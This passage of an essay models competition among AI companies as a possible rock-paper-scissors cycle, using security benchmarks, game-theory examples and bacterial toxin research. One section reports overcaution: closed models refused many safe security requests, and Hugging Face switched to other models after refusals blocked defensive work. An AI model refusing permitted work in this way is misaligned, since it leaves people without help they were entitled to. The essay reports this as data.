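Only Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered a choice between price and quality. For each of the other nine models, another model was both cheaper and more successful per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 cost almost 50 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and its success rate per attempt was 9.5 percentage points higher.

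A low price can also make up for lower capability. Four attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about 16 cents and produced at least one correct repair in 73.6 percent of tasks. A single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.85 and succeeded less often. Repeated attempts only help a buyer who can tell which one worked, for example by running tests. Where checking is hard, the more reliable model keeps its advantage.

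These price differences are a problem for the AI version of the colicin cycle. If hardening tripled DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's cost, the model would still cost about one-fifteenth as much as Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacterial experiments, the resistant strain was a mutant of the sensitive one, so the slower growth that came with resistance could decide the contest between them. Rival AI models differ in so many other ways that the cost of hardening may have little effect on which one wins, though it would matter more between lineages that were otherwise closely matched.

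The evidence on speed is weaker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report chess ratings for leading models and their smaller, faster versions, and the gap between the two varies widely. Gemini 3 Flash was only 28 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, so Pro would be expected to score about 54 percent against it. GPT-5 mini was 408 points behind GPT-5.2, which would be expected to score about 91 percent against it. A smaller model is therefore not always much worse at chess, but these ratings do not measure how fast the models played.

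Speed and price also depend on how a company runs a model. *ExploitBench* (2026), which tests how well agents can attack the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, found that some providers took more than ten times as long as others to complete the same number of turns. In one comparison, sending requests directly to a provider instead of through an intermediary halved the cost without changing the scores. An owner can therefore make a lineage faster or cheaper without making it less capable, at least until this kind of waste is gone.

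### Whether strong attackers are weak at something else

Early results suggested that AI agents were naturally better at defence than attack. In *BountyBench* (2025), three coding agents repaired 87.5 to 90 percent of the flaws they were given but exploited only 32.5 to 57.5 percent. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) attributed this advantage to the design of language models, which it described as better suited to recognising patterns than to inventing new attacks.

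Newer results do not support a general rule. Heldt and colleagues tested seven AI systems on attack and repair in five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions, and scored each task from 0 to 1:

| System | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
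| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The two columns use different scoring criteria, so it is safer to compare systems within a column than to compare attack scores with repair scores. The results do not establish that better attackers are worse repairers. The correlation between the columns is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven systems. Qwen3.8 Max fits the pattern of a trade-off, but GLM-5.3 was the best repairer and almost the best attacker.

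Heldt and colleagues also gave three older systems the same 209 published flaws. GPT-5.5 made the most successful attacks (201) and the most repairs (178). GPT-5.3-Codex made 40 fewer successful attacks but only three fewer repairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 was second at attack and last at repair. Models can therefore differ in how well they attack relative to how well they repair, but one model can also lead in both.

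Attacking and defending software share most of their steps. *ExploitBench* points out that defenders also need to reproduce a flaw and judge what an attacker could do with it. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) tested agents on *CyberGym-E2E*, which contains 920 real flaws. The agents were good at repairing flaws but struggled to find and reproduce them, which suggests that progress in these shared steps would help both sides.

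Saebo and colleagues tested the overlap more directly. They gave two models a *proof of concept*, a short demonstration that a flaw exists, and asked for a working attack. Defenders often produce such demonstrations. For those that already contained most of what an attack needs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes rose from 15 of 27 to 26 of 27.

A study of companies offers similar evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave some large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The share fell because the additional flaws went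 unexploited. Even so, a skill that could serve attackers evidently helped defenders.

The link between the hardened lineage and the attacker is therefore the weakest in the proposed cycle. The hardened lineage can win only if the ability to attack puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Toxin genes slow a bacterium's growth, and some of its kin have to burst to release the toxin. An AI lineage, however, seems to acquire much of its skill at attack along with its general programming skill, and its owner pays for an attack only when carrying one out. The general factor in benchmark scores also suggests that capable models tend to be good at many things.

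The clearest disadvantage of attack skill comes from companies' own precautions. Saebo and colleagues asked ten models for help with safe and risky security tasks. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate when it agreed to help, at 78 percent compared with 60 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, but it accepted only 38 percent of safe requests. The three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, rarely refused and completed the most safe requests overall.

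These refusals can drive customers away. While Hugging Face was responding to the July attack, leading models refused to help with important defensive work, so the company switched to less restricted open-weight models, which it ran itself, for that work only. The restrictions protect other people from misuse but do nothing to stop a rival from attacking the lineage, so the restricted models do not correspond to the hardened type in the cycle. Filters outside the models, along with automatic switches to another model, produced 99.5 percent of the closed models' refusals. A company could therefore loosen these controls without training a new model, if it were willing to accept the risk.

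### One owner with several types

A cycle among an attacking, a cheap and a hardened lineage would not divide power among several owners if one company owned all three. Unlike a bacterium, which is one type at a time, a company can own several. In simple models of ancient warfare, spearmen stop cavalry, cavalry ride down archers, and archers shoot spearmen from a distance. No type of soldier beats both of the others, but one commander can lead all three and use each to protect the rest.

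A cycle might even help large companies. Each type would lose to one of the others, so a company with all three could always counter a rival with only one. The advantage would go to whoever could afford the most types, and smaller companies might survive only if their large competitors held one another back.

How much a company gains from a portfolio depends on how much the results vary with the opponent. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested this with ten open-weight models in five two-player games, including Cournot duopoly, in which two firms decide how much to produce, and Chicken, in which two drivers decide whether to swerve. Every pair of models played each game 300 times.

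The best model changed with the game. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, earned the most in Cournot duopoly, while one of the smallest, Granite 4.1 3B, did best in Chicken and in a sealed-bid auction. Across all the games, size had a weak positive correlation with results (0.37), which became negative (−0.54) with price taken into account. An owner with several models could therefore benefit from using different ones for different tasks.

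Choosing a different model for each opponent helped much less. Mammadli and colleagues tested a selector that was given the opponent's identity and picked the model with the best earlier results against it. On a 0–100 scale weighting winnings and low cost equally, the selector scored 80.7 in Cournot duopoly, against 72.6 for the best single model. It gained about one point in three other games and lost two in Colonel Blotto, perhaps because the models played that game so similarly that the earlier results were mostly noise.

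In rock-paper-scissors, knowing the opponent's hand turns an even chance into a certain win. No game except Cournot duopoly showed a large gain, which suggests that these models had few strong counters to one another. However, the games do not measure displacement, and in most of them both players can do well. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones.

A company may not always know which opponent it faces, so the researchers also tested selectors that had to learn from results as they played. The best was a simple method that kept a running estimate of each model's performance and usually picked one that looked good, but it still did worse than the best single model in all five games. A selector that asked a language model to reflect on past rounds and choose had the lowest score in every game. Owning several types is therefore not enough without knowing when to use each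 one. Companies competing in public can at least see which products their rivals sell.

Customers can build portfolios too. In the test of finding and repairing flaws, the best single model solved 198 of the 250 tasks at least once, while Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226. Each of these three models belongs to a different company, so a customer who uses all of them helps keep several companies in business. If one company could match all three models' strengths itself, customers would have less need for its rivals.

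### Competitors that plan

Unlike bacteria, people who own AI lineages can foresee that displacing one rival will help another, and the AI systems themselves may be able to as well. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied this using repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In their tournaments, small language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another and against classic fixed strategies, and successful players multiplied between rounds.

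In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models often discussed how long a match might last and the opponent's strategy. Google's model adapted best, and in one tournament it overwhelmed all but one of its rivals, including OpenAI's model. These models are now old, and each had information only about its current match. The experiment is therefore evidence that language models reason about a single opponent, but it did not test whether they would spare one rival to contain another.

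A planner can escape a cycle by copying a rival's strength. In the example with four lineages, suppose A copies B's cheapness, raising its own score from 1 to 4 without losing anything else. A then beats B and C and ties with D, so no lineage beats it and the cycle is broken. Copying works only if the trade-offs are weak, since a strict trade-off would make A worse at something else. The evidence on hardening, price and attack suggests that many of the trade-offs are weak.

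A planner can also remove its counter early. In the unstable cycles described earlier, each lineage's counter is extremely rare when that lineage first comes close to a monopoly. Bacteria cannot take advantage of this, but a dominant company could buy the small rival or deny it chips before it grows. If A eliminates its counter, C, nothing can stop A from displacing B.

Foresight can also lead a competitor to protect the enemy of its counter. A three-way duel, or *truel*, shows why. Three people take turns to shoot until one is left. White hits one time in three, Gray two times in three, and Black every time. White shoots first, then Gray, then Black, and everyone can see how good the others are. White has three options:

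| White's first shot | White's chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| Aim at Gray | 26% |
| Aim at Black | 31% |
| Miss on purpose | 40% |

If White misses, Gray has to shoot at Black, because Black would otherwise kill Gray, the more dangerous opponent. Gray succeeds two times in three, and White then has the first shot in a duel with Gray, which White wins with probability 3/7. If Gray misses, Black kills Gray, and White has one shot at Black. White's total chance is therefore

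2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 percent

Shooting at Gray is White's worst choice because Gray is the only other person who might kill Black. After White deliberately misses, Black, the best shot, has the lowest chance of surviving, at 22 percent, compared with 38 percent for Gray.

This truel is a hierarchy, since Black is the best shot and White the worst, and only one person survives. In a version with a cycle, A can shoot only B, B can shoot only C, C can shoot only A, and nobody misses. If A kills B, nobody can shoot C, so C can safely kill A. The same is true for the others, so whoever fires first dies. Three players who understand this and want to survive will hold their fire, and all three can live indefinitely. Foresight therefore makes this cycle more stable than it would be among bacteria, which would go on attacking.

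AI companies would find it harder to hold back. A company that stops competing for a rival's customers gives up revenue, its investors may object, and an explicit agreement not to compete would often be illegal. The standoff also depends on each player having only one possible target. If A secretly acquires a weapon that can hit C, it can kill C first, and then B, who cannot shoot A.

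## When one lineage improves on every axis

Every loop in the previous section depended on each lineage having a weakness that one rival could exploit. A company might reduce all of its lineage's weaknesses at once by releasing a model that is more capable, cheaper, faster and harder to attack than its predecessor. The fourth premise is that a cycle can survive this kind of unequal improvement.

A lineage can improve on every axis without becoming the best on every axis. Similarly, a shop that cuts all its prices by 5 percent may still charge more than the shop next door for most items. A lineage's improvement breaks a cycle only if the lineage catches up with its counter on the qualities that decide their contest.

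### Three thresholds in the four-lineage example

In the example with four lineages, one lineage beats another by scoring higher on more axes. A scores 4 on capability, 1 on cheapness, 2 on speed and 3 on defence. Its counter, D, scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the same axes. Suppose A raises all four of its scores by the same amount while its rivals' scores don't change.

D leads A by 1 on cheapness, speed and defence. If A improves by 0.5 on every axis, D is still ahead on those three and still wins. If A improves by more than 1 on every axis, it is ahead of D on all four, and no lineage beats it. Of the other two rivals, C leads A by 2 on cheapness and speed, and B leads it by 3 on cheapness alone.

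| Increase in all of A's scores | A against D | A against C | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Loses 1–3 | Ties 2–2 | Wins 3–1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Wins 4–0 | Ties 2–2 | Wins 3–1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Wins 4–0 | Wins 4–0 | Wins 3–1 |
| More than 3 | Wins 4–0 | Wins 4–0 | Wins 4–0 |

The cycle breaks above 1. Between 1 and 2, A displaces B and D but only ties with C, so A and C could both remain. Above 2, A beats every rival, even though B is still cheaper. A could therefore displace all the other lineages well before it becomes the best on every axis, which happens only above 3.

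A can also break the loop by improving on one axis, as in the earlier example of copying B's cheapness, and a gain of slightly more than 1 on that axis is enough. But improving on every axis does not break the loop if A's rivals improve by similar amounts. If A gains 2.5 on each axis while the others gain 2, A improves by only 0.5 relative to D on each axis, and D still wins.

The thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 come from invented scores. In general, the first threshold depends on how far ahead the counter is, so a small improvement can break a cycle whose members are closely matched.

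### What happens to the shares

The following illustration uses the replicator equation with three types to show how a broad improvement changes their shares. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A win is worth +1, a loss −1, and a meeting with one's own type 0. A also receives a bonus, s, in every meeting, whoever the opponent is. If the shares of the three types are a, b and c, their average payoffs are

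A: b − c + s

B: c − a

C: a − b

The shares stand still when the three payoffs are equal. When we add the payoffs together, the shares cancel and leave s, so each payoff must be s/3. C's payoff then gives b = a − s/3, and B's gives c = a + s/3. Since the shares add up to 1, the solution is

a = 1/3, b = (1 − s)/3, c = (1 + s)/3

If s is 0.5, for example, the shares are 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C. The payoffs are then 1/6 − 1/2 + 1/2 for A, 1/2 − 1/3 for B and 1/3 − 1/6 for C. All three equal 1/6, as they should.

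| Bonus s | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 3% | 63% |
| Above 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A has an advantage against everyone, yet its share does not grow until s reaches 1. The bonus helps A multiply, which is good for C and bad for B. With fewer B to hold it back, C grows until the extra damage it does to A cancels the bonus. (An advantage against B alone would be even worse for A, whose share would fall, as the earlier calculation with kill rates showed.)

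At s = 1, B's share is zero. In a population of only A and C, A's payoff is s − c and C's is a. Since a + c = 1, A's share grows whenever s is greater than 1, until A is the whole population.

A may not get that far. This game has equal gains and losses, so the equilibrium is neutral, and the population circles it without approaching it. For a given s, the quantity a × b^(1−s) × c^(1+s) stays constant along each orbit, which lets us calculate how rare each type becomes. With s = 0.5 and a population of 10,000, on the orbit where B's minimum is one individual, A never falls below about 58 and C never falls below about 290. B is therefore the most likely to die out by chance. If it does, C has no counter and displaces A, so a moderate improvement in A could end with only A's counter surviving.

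The threshold is less abrupt if rare types recover faster than losing types decline. If a win is worth 2 and a loss −1, the shares settle at constant values, and A's share rises slowly from 33 to 40 percent as its bonus s goes from 0 to 1.4, where B disappears. Between 1.4 and 2, A and C coexist while A's share rises steeply, and at 2 only A remains. In both versions, C can recover from rarity only if its gain from beating A exceeds A's bonus.

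A lineage's market share could therefore be a poor guide to how close it is to breaking a cycle. In the first version, A has the same share at s = 0.9 as at s = 0, and the only visible signs are that B's share is shrinking and C's is growing.

### Bacteria that evolve away the cost of resistance

In the colicin cycle, the sensitive strain displaces the resistant one because resistance slows growth. If the resistant strain could stay resistant without growing more slowly, neither of the other strains could displace it. When Weber and colleagues rearranged the strains' growth rates so that the resistant strain grew fastest, it alone survived.

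Bacteria can also make this kind of change themselves. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* (MacLean and Vogwill, 2014) reviews the evidence on antibiotic resistance, which usually slows growth too. Schrag and Perrot let streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* evolve without the drug, expecting them to lose their resistance. The bacteria stayed resistant and acquired further mutations that restored their growth. Later experiments found this *compensatory adaptation* in many species and with at least eight classes of antibiotic.

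A lineage can quickly improve on every axis. *Bacteria can compensate the fitness costs of amplified resistance genes* describes an experiment in which 16 resistant mutants each evolved in three separate lines. Within 100 generations, most had recovered some or all of their lost growth, and several grew about as fast as the original strains.

However, resistant bacteria in patients are usually still less fit than sensitive ones. MacLean and Vogwill found 13 studies that compared the two from the same setting, and the resistant bacteria were less fit in 12. Resistance also tends to decline when people stop taking the drug. In children treated with amoxicillin, for example, resistance in one group of bacteria returned to its earlier level within 12 weeks. Even in tuberculosis, where infections are long and the evidence for compensation is among the best, researchers found it in only about 30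 percent of drug-resistant samples.

MacLean and Vogwill suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that compensation is often incomplete, and some compensatory mutations that work well in the laboratory are less effective in a living animal. The second is that laboratory populations usually grow from a single resistant cell, so the resistant bacteria have no sensitive rivals. In a patient, some sensitive cells usually survive the drug and can displace resistant cells that have not yet adapted.

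A formula in their paper shows how fast this can happen. An average resistance mutation lowers fitness by about 20 percent. At that rate, sensitive cells that start as 1 percent of the survivors equal the resistant cells in number after about 21 generations. The mutants in the experiment above had 100 generations to adapt, with an antibiotic keeping sensitive competitors away. The formula leaves out possible compensation and the drug's lingering effects, so 21 generations is a rough estimate.

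If no sensitive cells survive, the bacteria have to produce a new one by mutation. In a population of a million cells, MacLean and Vogwill expect the exact reverse mutation only about once every 10,000 generations, and most of these mutants would die out by chance while still rare. A counter that has survived in small numbers can therefore act hundreds of times sooner than one that has to evolve first.

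### Strains with several toxins

A strain that produces several colicins might also have no resistant competitor. Different colicins enter a cell through different surface proteins, so a mutation that blocks one often leaves the cell open to others.

Budič, Rijavec and colleagues (2011), in *Escherichia coli Bacteriocins*, tested this with purified colicins. When they treated *E. coli* with a single colicin, the bacteria started growing again after about nine hours, and the survivors were resistant. With a mixture of three, the bacteria grew back if the researchers added the toxins only at the start, but not if they added more every three hours. With a mixture of five, no resistance appeared during the 24-hour test.

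The mixture also worked against bacteria from patients. Of 105 strains from bloodstream infections, between 13 and 53 percent resisted each of the five colicins, depending on the colicin, but only 2 percent resisted all five together. The toxins were purified, however, so the test left out the burden of producing them. It shows how well the victims can resist, not whether a five-toxin producer would win.

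*Multiplicity of type 6 secretion system toxins limits the evolution of resistance* reports a similar test with living attackers. *Acinetobacter baylyi* uses a spear-like device to inject toxins into neighbouring cells. The researchers exposed *E. coli* to attackers with one toxin or several over many generations. Attackers with several toxins drove many of the *E. coli* populations extinct, and the rest developed little resistance. When the attackers had only one toxin, *E. coli* often evolved resistance, sometimes to toxins it had never been exposed to.

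Natural selection has not filled the gut with strains that make many toxins, as it should have if making extra toxins had no drawback. *Bacteriocin synthesis in uropathogenic and commensal Escherichia coli* reports that 55 percent of 411 strains in a comparison group made colicins or similar toxins. About 46 percent of these producers made one identifiable type, 28 percent made two, and only 12 percent carried genes for three or more. Among producers from urinary tract infections, 20 percent carried genes for three or more.

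Bacteria evidently don't accumulate weapons without limit. Growth costs are one likely reason, and retaliation is another. Potent colicins provoke rival producers to release more of their own, so a more powerful weapon can expose its producer to a stronger counterattack. Majeed and colleagues found that colicins that kill by making holes in membranes generally provoke only a mild response, and they point out that 13 of the 22 known colicins work this way.

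### The Darwinian demon

In biology, a *Darwinian demon* is an imaginary organism that is the best at everything that affects its survival and reproduction, so it would drive every competitor extinct. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* argues that it cannot evolve because trade-offs are universal. The diversity of life is indirect evidence for this, but *About Darwinian Demons, varying winners and lost losers in phytoplankton*, a post by one of the researchers behind a study of Lake Constance, notes that surprisingly little direct evidence of trade-offs exists in natural communities.

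In *The shape of a defense-growth trade-off governs seasonal trait dynamics*, Ehrlich, Kath and Gaedke (2020) compared 36 types of phytoplankton (tiny drifting algae and bacteria) using 21 years of samples. They measured defence by how readily a common grazer eats each type. Well-defended types tended to grow slowly (rank correlation −0.61), and no type was best at both defence and growth. When grazing increased in early summer, the community shifted towards better-defended, slower-growing types.

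However, the trade-off is loose. At the same level of defence, diatoms and green algae generally grew faster than other types, so a type could be ahead on one axis without being behind on the other. The growth and defence values also came from a statistical model that uses body size and ancestry to fill gaps in laboratory data, which could make the pattern look neater than it is.

Other trade-offs that biologists have taken for granted may not exist. Kiørboe and Thomas (2020), in *Heterotrophic eukaryotes show a slow-fast continuum, not a gleaner–exploiter trade-off*, studied organisms that live by eating other organisms or their remains. They conclude that these organisms do not show the trade-off ecologists often assume between doing well when food is scarce and doing well when it is plentiful. They suggest that a trade-off between growing fast and avoiding predators, like the one in Lake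 Constance, more plausibly explains the differences they saw.

A Darwinian demon may be impossible even though many organisms can improve in several ways at once. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* explains this with a *Pareto front*, the set of the best physically possible combinations of traits. A strain on the front can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another, but a strain below it can improve in every respect, and strains that don't improve can lose to those that do.

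### Whether AI lineages improve on several axes together

Most AI models seem to be well below the front. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' test of repairing security flaws, nine of the eleven models had a rival that was both cheaper and more successful per attempt. Other companies have already achieved these better combinations, so the owners of the nine models could in principle improve on both axes at once.

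These results compare rival companies' models from 2026, but the fourth premise is about one lineage improving over time. The evidence for that is more piecemeal. In Saebo and colleagues' security tests, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded more often than Claude Opus 4.8 when it agreed to help. The RAISED training method made Google's Gemma much harder to attack without making it worse at ordinary tasks. Each test covers one or two axes, and none follows a lineage on all four from one version to the next.

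There are reasons to expect gains on several axes at once, though. More efficient software for running a model can make each answer both cheaper and faster. A company that raises more money can also spend more on improving capability, cost, speed and defence at the same time. An organism faces a stricter limit because it has to divide the food it can get among growth, defence and reproduction.

An AI lineage may therefore come closer to being a Darwinian demon than any bacterium could, at least for a while. It would still have to improve faster than its rivals, which can also use better chips and published research. If everyone's costs halve, the ranking of prices that decides a contest may stay the same.

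### Why leapfrogging is not a cycle

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Frequent changes of leader can occur in a plain hierarchy, so turnover among the companies at the top of a ranking doesn't by itself show rock-paper-scissors competition.

Suppose three companies, X, Y and Z, take turns releasing models, and the successive models score 10, 11, 12 and 13. The four models form a hierarchy in order of release. The lead loops from X to Y to Z and back to X only because X released a new model, which scores 13. X's old model, which scores 10, would still lose to both Y's and Z's.

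To distinguish leapfrogging from a cycle, researchers can freeze every model and test all of them against one another, including those that have lost the lead. If newer models always win, the companies are leapfrogging. If an old model beats the current leader, and the leader beats a third model that beats the old one, there is a cycle. Counting changes at the top can't distinguish the two, because it relies on a ranking, and a ranking can't contain a cycle.

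The poker results come close to such a case, because GPT-5 mini beat the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5.2 led at poker and lost to no other model.

Leapfrogging can keep several companies in business without a cycle. If the lead passes to another company before customers have finished switching, no company stays ahead long enough to displace the rest. This resembles the changing conditions that let Gause keep his weaker *Paramecium* alive. In some of the 17 changes, a company may have replaced its own leading model, in which case the lead did not pass to a rival.

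In a cycle, a company that has fallen behind can recover without improving its models, because its lineage beats whichever rival has become common. With leapfrogging, it has to repeatedly produce a better model than everyone else's. If it runs out of money, data or chips for one round, it has no built-in advantage over the leader to rely on, and ordinary competitive exclusion can follow.

### Improvement against response

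A leader can improve steadily without breaking a cycle if its rivals match its gains soon enough. In the three-way game, if A's improvements add g to its bonus each month and rivals match each gain T months later, the bonus levels off at g × T. The cycle survives if g × T is less than 1.

For example, if A gains 0.1 a month and its rivals match each gain after six months, the bonus stops growing at 0.6 and A still has a counter. If they take twelve months, the bonus reaches 1 in the tenth month, before they have matched the first gain, and A no longer has a counter.

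When ability compounds, a constant delay produces a growing lead. If A's ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, and its rivals reach each level six months later, A's lead is 0.29 at the start, 0.59 after a year and 1.17 after two years. The ratio doesn't change, because A's ability is always 1.41 times that of its rivals. Whether A breaks the cycle therefore depends on whether differences or ratios decide the contests. A buyer comparing prices may care about ratios, while an attack that works only above some level of skill depends on the difference between the attacker's skill and the defence it faces.

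Rivals seem to catch up quickly in general capability, given the seven weeks between leaders, but they may take longer to match the quality that lets a counter win. For example, a rival could match the leader's benchmark scores in two months and still need years to match its low price, if that price comes from data centres or chips that the leader designed itself.

The response is fastest if the counter already exists, like the sensitive bacteria that survive a drug. A small AI lineage with the right strength needs only more users and computing power. A company without a counter must first find the leader's weakness and train a model to exploit it. Millidge estimated that training a successor model takes three to six months. The leader could release an improved version in that time.

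Even after a counter appears, it has to win back customers before the leader can make its position permanent. A model that beats the leader in tests but takes two years to attract users does not protect anyone during those two years.

### Whether a broken cycle can form again

The way to restore a cycle depends on how it broke. In the three-way game, if B dies out by chance while A's bonus is below 1, all three match-ups would still have the same winners. Anyone who had saved B's weights could restart the cycle by relaunching B, though they would also need to relaunch A if C had already displaced it. If A's bonus has passed 1, C no longer beats A, so relaunching an old lineage doesn't help. Someone has to improve C or build a new lineage that beats A.

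KataGo kept losing to new adversaries after each repair, which gives some reason to expect that rivals will find new ways to beat even a lineage that looks better on every measured axis. But KataGo's adversaries had a frozen copy to practise against, and a company may not give its rivals one.

Trade-offs may also return once a lineage reaches the Pareto front, where it can improve on one axis only by getting worse on another. A rival can then specialise in whatever the lineage's owner neglects. This depends on the front staying still long enough for someone to reach it, and new chips and training methods keep moving it. If only one company has access to them, it can keep improving on every axis while its rivals face the old limits.

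Rivals can also copy the leader. Bacteria do this when a plasmid with toxin genes passes from an attacker to its victim. *Horizontal gene transfer of molecular weapons can reshape bacterial competition* reports that such transfers had a limited effect on which strain won when the competitors were otherwise identical. Its model predicts a larger effect if each side has a nutrient that the other cannot use, since victims that acquire the weapon can then grow on theirs. Similarly, an AI company that copies a leader's methods may benefit more if it already has customers or data that the leader can't reach.

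However, copying may restore competition without restoring a cycle. If every rival adopts A's strengths, the lineages become more alike, as the Core War champions did, and none has a special advantage against A. Several companies might then coexist as near-equals. But without a rival especially suited to beating the leader, even a slight lasting advantage could let one company displace the rest, unless they serve separate niches.

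The first argument against restoration is that a leader can use its gains to protect its lead. It can spend extra revenue on computing power and use its best models to help develop the next ones, which increases g in the calculation above. It can also increase T, the time its rivals need, by withholding access to its models, buying promising challengers or reserving scarce chips.

A broad lead also makes a successful challenge less likely. *E. coli* could evolve resistance to one toxin in hours but not to five at once. Similarly, an AI challenger may have to match a leader's capability, price, speed and defence to displace it. If it had an independent one in ten chance of catching up on each of the four in a given year, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of catching up on all four that year. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. Some *E. coli* that evolved against one toxin also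 became resistant to others, and a company that finds a better way to train or run its models may likewise catch up on several axes together.
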